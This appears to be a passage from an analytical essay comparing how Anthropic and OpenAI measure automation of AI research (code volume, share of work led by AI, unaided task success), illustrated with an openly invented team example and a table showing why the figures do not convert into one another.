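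People can also lower the rate by giving agents harder tasks. In OpenAI's September data, researchers appeared to be increasingly handing over higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult. Agents could therefore have improved by more or by less than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

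Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving successive models the same fixed set of tasks, but those tasks may not look much like the work people really do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, which come mainly from benchmarks, may not reflect automation in practice. OpenAI's measure follows real work, but the selection of tasks changes over time.

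### One week counted in three ways

A hypothetical team of ten researchers added 5,000 lines of code a week in 2024. This week they and their agents add 225,000. The team does 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. People choose all the projects and do 50 of the tasks themselves, including the planning. They give the other 50 to agents, which complete 23 without help.

Agents led 20 of those 23 tasks, because 20 started from a broad prompt and the other 3 from detailed instructions. Agents also led 6 tasks in which they did most of the work but needed a correction. The first row of the table shows how the week would look under each measure, and each of the other rows shows the effect of one change by the team.

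| Week | Code compared with 2024 | Share of work led by AI | Unaided success on tasks handed over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As described | 45 times | 26% | 46% |
| Agents use twice as many lines for the same tasks | 90 times | 26% | 46% |
| People take back ten tasks that agents were failing | About 45 times | 26% | 58% |
| People also hand over ten planning tasks, and agents lead them but need a correction on each | About 45 times | 36% | 38% |

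The numbers are invented, and I chose them to match the published ones.

 A single team could therefore produce all three at once, even though the published figures come from two companies.

The last row matters most to anyone worried about AI taking over research. In that row, agents have begun to do some of the planning, and only the share of work they lead goes up. The code count hardly changes, and the success rate falls.

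Code share and unaided success can also differ widely for the same tasks. If an agent writes all the code in four tasks but a person has to correct the agent in three of them, it has written 100% of the code and completed only 25% of the tasks unaided. Engineers at Anthropic may therefore step in often even though Claude accounts for over 90% of contributions. Conversely, an agent can monitor a training run very well and add almost no code.

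#### Why the figures don't convert into one another

The 45-fold figure is a ratio with no upper limit, and another doubling would make it 90-fold. The 26% is a share of a changing total and can rise at most about 3.8-fold, to 100%. The 46% is the success rate for tasks people handed over, so it doesn't measure how much work they kept.

Comparing growth rates doesn't solve this, because they depend heavily on the starting value. The share of work Claude led rose more than 26-fold in six months, which looks close to the 45-fold rise in code, but it started below 1% in February. If it had started at 2%, the rise would have been 13-fold, though almost the same amount of work would have shifted to Claude. OpenAI's success rate only doubled, partly because it started at 23%.

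The 26% also can't be converted into a speedup. With a fixed workload, removing 26% of the human work would make a team 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because people still spend time supervising the tasks Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with many of the tasks it doesn't lead. The index is therefore compatible with METR's higher estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

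#### What each measure is good for

Of the three measures, code volume is the easiest to collect and the best for planning how many reviewers and servers are needed. In its September report, OpenAI called such data easy to gather but hard to interpret. It said that success on researchers' tasks could be more useful but was complex to measure and validate.

OpenAI's rates, especially those for separate types of work, are more useful to a manager deciding whether to let an agent do a job unsupervised. The 46% average is little help to someone whose job is serving code. Anthropic's index is better for judging how much of the research process people still direct themselves, which matters for oversight as well as speed.

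None of the three measures how much the work is worth. OpenAI came closer by asking 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people. Agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day at the time, so by this rough calculation an agent's workday added about an eighth as much value as a person's. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they show how much the amount of agent activity can differ from its value.

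All of these measures are especially likely to miss the work of choosing projects, because it takes so little time and text. OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. That is weak evidence that people still do the planning, since even a decisive plan can be a paragraph long. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

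If choosing projects takes 5% of researchers' time, AI could lead 95% of the work by Anthropic's measure while people still made every choice of direction. Those choices could then limit the pace of the whole company, as OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to do. If AI took over those choices too, the measure would rise by only five points.

Outsiders can't yet compare how much work AI completes or leads at Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company has published a different measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A shared task list would help. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by Epoch AI's six categories, so it could report the share of work its agents lead in each one, and Anthropic could report how often Claude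 finishes tasks in the same categories unaided.
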